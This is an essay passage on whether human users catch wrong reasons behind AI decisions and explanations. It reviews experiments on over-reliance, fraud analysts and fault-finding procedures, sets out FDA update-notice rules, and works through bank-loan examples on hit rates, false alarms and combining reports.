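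Larger recent experiments tested how good people's corrections are. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues recruited 713 people online and showed them blurred photographs, each with a box marking the area that had supposedly led an image classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. Every photograph did contain a face, so a misplaced box meant the classifier had given the right answer for the wrong reason. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide exactly when it would be wrong.

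The corrections were mostly good. When the box was already in the right place, participants' final boxes covered 80% of the face on average in the first experiment and 84% in the second. When it was in the wrong place, they covered 69% in both. If participants in the first experiment had left all the wrong boxes alone, coverage would have been 12.5%, so they corrected most of the error. Difficult pictures reduced coverage more than misplaced boxes did. In the first experiment, coverage was 88% on easy pictures and 62% on difficult ones.

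The researchers mainly wanted to know whether early experience with a system biases later corrections. Earlier studies had given reason for concern. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people who first saw a system do well came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who first saw it fail underestimated it. A 2020 study found that people trusted a model less after correcting it. In the new experiments, the order in which people saw the errors made little difference, though those who saw most of them early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult pictures.

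These results are reassuring about tasks in which the right reason is visible. Everyone knows what a face looks like, even if blurring makes one hard to find. But a patient who corrects a diagnostic system may be mistaken about which symptoms matter, and her correction would then teach the system a new wrong reason. If many users share the system, her correction could affect their results too.

A correction can also fail even when the user is right. If a lender makes its model ignore an applicant's school, the model may infer the school from her postcode, and the explanation will look better while the decisions stay the same. The user or the lender therefore has to repeat the input test after the correction.

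### What users need to be told about updates

All these checks are easier for users who know that a system has changed. In the second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, participants corrected two sets of pictures, with a supposed update in between. In the first set, the classifier placed 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correctly, depending on the participant's group. In the second set, it placed 60% correctly for everyone, and the three groups agreed with it at almost the same rate (63%, 62% and 61%), as if they had started afresh.

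The researchers conclude that people adapt well to a changed model if they know about the update. But every participant was notified, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notice helped. People who hadn't been told might have adapted just as well after seeing a few pictures.

American rules on medical devices show what a duty to give notice can involve. A manufacturer normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, federal law has also let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Under FDA guidance on AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their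 benefits and risks.

The law allows the FDA to require labelling that people need to use the device safely as it changes, and to require notification if the device does not function as the plan intended. The guidance recommends telling users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that they know an update may change how it performs or how they should use it. It also recommends revising the labelling as changes take effect.

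The labelling provides more information than most users of AI systems get, but it would not necessarily reveal whether the system's reasons had changed. A radiologist might learn that the updated system detects slightly more tumours without learning that it now relies on a different part of the scan. The labelling is also written mainly for the device's operators, and a patient whose scan the device reads may never hear of the update.

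An update notice that helped people check the system's reasons would give the date of the change and the version number, and state whether the provider had changed the model, its instructions, its reference data or its use of memory. It would list the kinds of cases whose results changed most between the old and new versions. It would also explain whether explanations issued before the update still apply and how to have an earlier case run again.

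The provider of a system that learns continuously could keep dated copies of it and compare them at regular intervals, since people would stop reading notices sent after every small change. For stored memory, the most useful notice is a short message when the assistant saves something, because the user can then correct a mistake before it affects an answer.

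## Measuring whether users catch wrong reasons

Asking a bank's customers how much they trust its explanations of its decisions, or how satisfied they are with them, does not show whether they notice when a reason is bad.

### Trust, preference and agreement

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that people tend to trust an AI system more when it is more explainable, though the effect varied greatly between studies. Whether this is good depends on the system. If the bank's model favours people who went to a certain school, a customer who reads its explanation and trusts it more has missed the fault. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanation was misleading as when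 it truthfully revealed the bias.

People can also prefer explanations that are less helpful for catching an AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, gave its answer with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. Participants recognised the AI's errors better with the photographs, but trusted and preferred the lists. In a separate experiment, where people only had to predict the AI's answer, they trusted and preferred the photographs.

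Agreement with the AI is also ambiguous, because people may agree after checking an answer or because they have stopped checking. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) suggests a reason, as its participants over-relied on the AI partly because they trusted it more and felt they understood it better.

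*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured usefulness, 23 that measured how well people did the task with the system's help, and two that measured reliance. Task performance is the most informative of these measures, but a doctor can make every diagnosis correctly and still overlook a bad reason behind the AI's advice.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

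Most experiments on over-reliance give people some wrong answers and count how many they reject. A person who knows the right answer can reject a wrong one without reading the explanation, but she has little cause to examine the reason behind an answer she knows is right.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option.

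Of the people who were shown this hidden instruction, 87% missed it, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. They weren't careless about the task itself, since they did about as well as people in an earlier laboratory study. But the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and that choice was right. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

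The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and their analysis of the 283 participants was exploratory. An odd instruction also isn't the same as a bad reason, but someone who skips an explanation because she agrees with the answer will miss one as easily as the other.

### A trial that counts hits and false alarms

To measure detection, researchers have to know which decisions rest on a wrong reason, so they have to plant the fault themselves. The bank could train one model that uses only income and debts, and another that also favours a certain school. It would then change the school on each application to confirm which decisions depended on it. Using past loans, for which it knows who repaid, it could assemble 200 cases:

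| | Sound reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 cases | 40 cases |
| Wrong answer | 40 cases | 40 cases |

Participants should say whether each decision rests on a bad reason and, if so, name it. A hit is a faulty case in which someone names the school. A false alarm is a sound case that someone reports as faulty. One group should see only the applications and the decisions, because people may become suspicious even without an explanation. Alternatively, everyone could see the decision first and the explanation later. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design to separate their effects.

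The cases with right answers are the most revealing. Suppose the bank tests two styles of explanation and gets these results:

| Participants saw | Faulty cases reported | Sound cases reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 points |
| Explanation A | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 40 points |
| Explanation B | 24 of 40 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0 points |

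Explanation A helped people tell faulty decisions from sound ones, while explanation B only made them suspicious of everything. A study that counted only hits would rate the two equally good. With only 40 faulty cases, the 60% hit rate would also be uncertain by about 15 points either way, even if every judgment were independent.

To test an adaptive system, the bank could switch from the sound model to the faulty one halfway through the trial and tell only half the participants about the update. The bank would learn whether people notice a new reason, and whether telling them about the update helps. The trial would still miss factual errors that only the real applicant could recognise.

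Few published experiments closely resemble this design. Adebayo and colleagues' studies of saliency maps planted false cues and included sound models, but participants rated whole models instead of reporting individual decisions. The online tests of CW-Net's driving explanations mostly measured whether people could predict the car's behaviour.

### How often a report would be right

Even with a good hit rate, most reports can be false when wrong reasons are rare. Suppose that 2% of a bank's 10,000 decisions rest on a wrong reason, and that customers report 60% of these and 20% of the rest. They will report 120 of the 200 faulty decisions and 1,960 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only about 6% of the 2,080 reports will be right.

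In general, if a share π of decisions is faulty, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of reports that are right is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

Now suppose the bank asks people to inspect only 1,000 decisions, chosen so that 20% are faulty:

| | All decisions | Preselected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions inspected | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty decisions among them | 200 | 200 |
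| True reports | 120 | 120 |
| False reports | 1,960 | 160 |
| Share of reports that are right | 6% | 43% |

If a bank employee needs 15 minutes to investigate each report, the work falls from 520 hours to 70, and the bank finds the same number of faults. This is optimistic because it assumes that the preselected group contains as many faulty decisions as the full set, while a real selection would miss some. After an update, the bank could start with the applications on which the old and new models disagree, or those where a monitor shows that an unusual factor has gained weight.

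Reducing false alarms can help more than finding more faults. If customers inspected all 10,000 decisions and caught every faulty one, but reported 20% of the sound ones too, 9% of their reports would be right. If they instead kept catching 60% of the faulty decisions but reported just 5% of the sound ones, 20% of their reports would be right.

A report that has only a 6% chance of being right can still be worth checking. A fault is about three times as likely as it was before the report, and a brief review is a small burden compared with a wrongly refused mortgage. Such a report alone isn't enough reason for the bank to reverse a decision.

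### Combining reports from many people

Suppose the bank shows each of the 10,000 decisions to five people and investigates a decision only when at least three report it. If they judge independently, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, the bank will investigate about 68% of the faulty decisions and 6% of the sound ones. That is about 137 faulty decisions and 568 sound ones, so about 19% of the investigations find a fault. If the bank requires four people to agree, about half the investigations find a fault, but they catch only about 67 of the 200 faulty decisions. Either way, people make 50,000 inspections instead of 10,000.

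The gain from voting depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose the same 1,960 sound decisions look wrong to everyone, perhaps because the model penalises very high incomes and nobody realises that these applicants have irregular earnings. All five people will report them all, and voting will remove none of these false reports. Customers who have read the same news story about postcodes may likewise all blame the postcode.

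Some faults are hidden from almost everyone. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people looked for faults in a game-playing AI. All 32 people in the comparison group missed the same one of its ten faults. Another 32 people like them might well have missed it too.

Loan applicants usually see only their own decisions, so the bank would have to combine reports that name the same factor instead of votes on the same case. If forty applicants complain that their school counted against them, the bank has good reason to change the school on a sample of applications and check whether the decisions change. A clear result from that test would be better evidence than more complaints.

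### Fraud analysts under realistic conditions

Researchers who pooled experiments on explanations found that people performed little or no better with the AI's answer and an explanation than with the answer alone. Studies with a greater risk of bias tend to report larger gains. Two studies on credit card fraud show how much an experiment's design can affect its conclusion.

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts at a large online retailer to identify fraudulent purchases, and reported that explanations of a model's risk score made the analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts but new transactions, and made the task more like the analysts' real job. They reduced the share of fraudulent transactions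 from half to 15%, the rate in the cases the analysts normally review. The analysts could now pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, and the researchers measured the revenue lost through mistakes as well as accuracy.

Each condition covered 500 transactions. TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME are methods of feature attribution, and two further conditions used meaningless explanations:

| Analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases flagged | Revenue lost |
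|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79.2 s | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.3 s | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 56.3 s | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 62.2 s | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

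The risk score made analysts faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down by about 16 seconds per transaction with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter, and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. But the analysts said they were sure of their decisions more often, by over ten percentage points, so the explanations would have looked helpful in an evaluation based on confidence.

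Accuracy would also have been misleading. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time. That is better than the analysts did in any condition, but such an analyst would have let through all the fraud.

The study can't show which of its changes overturned the earlier result. With only three analysts, the researchers also had to run the conditions one after another, so practice may have affected the times. The analysts were looking for fraudulent purchases, not flaws in the model's reasons, so the results don't directly measure whether users catch wrong reasons. They do give strong reason to doubt that a general-purpose explanation will help experts at work.

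### Easy and hard decisions

Explanations may help mainly when people could have found the answer themselves. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and 97 of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced its suggestion. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified.

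They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The 0.2 is the lowest possible value of a, which happens when people split equally among five answers. If 84% choose the same profession, d is 0.2, and if 52% do, it is 0.6.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights followed the wrong suggestion less often than people who saw only the suggestion. This advantage shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared for the hardest biographies. This decline was statistically significant for agreement with the AI, but not for the share of correct answers. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights did worse than people who had no AI.

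Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need some idea of the right answer before they can check an explanation against it. If so, explanations help least when people most need advice. But people can know which factors should count without knowing the right answer. A loan applicant may not know whether the bank should lend to her, but still recognise that the school she attended is a bad reason for its decision. The experiment didn't test this kind of knowledge.

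### Looking for faults step by step

The ten faults that Khanna and colleagues used were closer to wrong reasons, because they were errors in an AI's predictions about a strategy game. For example, the AI predicted that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. The faults arose naturally, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. The 65 participants knew this type of game but had never taken a class in AI.

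All participants saw the same detailed diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the results it predicted. Thirty-three of them also followed a procedure adapted from the US Army's reviews after training exercises. They wrote down what the AI had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time, answering similar questions about each problem they found.

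| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

The procedure helped with every fault, which is encouraging evidence that ordinary users can learn to inspect an AI's reasoning. The paper reports that it made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of faults found roughly tripled.

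Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and over four-fifths of their reports matched none of the actual faults. They also spent more time on the task. The researchers had told everyone that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems. Since nobody examined a sound AI, the experiment can't show how often the procedure would lead people to report faults in one.

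He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether practice at finding an AI's mistakes makes people better at judging its advice. Their 234 participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words it had used. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise. They saw eight more reviews, corrected the highlights, said whether the AI was right and then learned the answers. The AI was wrong about half of these reviews, so that people would see its weaknesses.

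After the exercise, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 28% of the time, down from 34%, but they became no better at sticking to a correct judgment when the AI was wrong. Participants across the study had underestimated the AI from the start, guessing that it got about six reviews in ten right. The exercise seems to have made people trust the AI less without helping them judge when its advice was right, though tiredness may explain some of the decline, since sessions lasted about 51 minutes on average.

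### Remedies and their costs

A common proposal is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. But people can become attached to their first choice. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, when the AI disagreed with participants, they changed a wrong choice only 48% of the time if the AI was right and gave up a correct choice 34% of the time if it was wrong.

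Having users decide before they see the AI's answer also does little to help them catch wrong reasons behind right answers. If the AI then agrees with them, they have even less cause to read its explanation. Having them also list the factors that should count, as when reading highlights, may work better. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead recommends asking users why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. Either measure would need to be tested on sound decisions as well as flawed ones, because prompting people to look for faults can also increase false alarms.

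Another option is to give people explanations they can check against something they know. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving doctors relevant medical literature instead of an account of the model's workings. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a test in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Standard highlights made users more confident but led to worse decisions. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, led to better decisions than the model's score alone. These highlights help people do the task themselves but don't show why the model chose a match, so they can reduce over-reliance while leaving a wrong reason hidden. Someone also has to design new ones for each kind of work.

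Training could help if it teaches people what a good reason looks like. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations can direct people's attention to the features that matter and help them learn when to rely on their own judgment. The fraud analysts said that their usual work, unlike the experiment, gave them feedback to learn from. But the hotel review exercise also gave feedback, so feedback alone is not enough. A better course might mix sound and faulty reasons in realistic proportions and penalise false alarms as well as misses.

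The effect of explanations may depend on the user. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do.

All these measures take time. A fraud analyst who spends 16 extra seconds on each of 500 purchases will need more than two additional hours.
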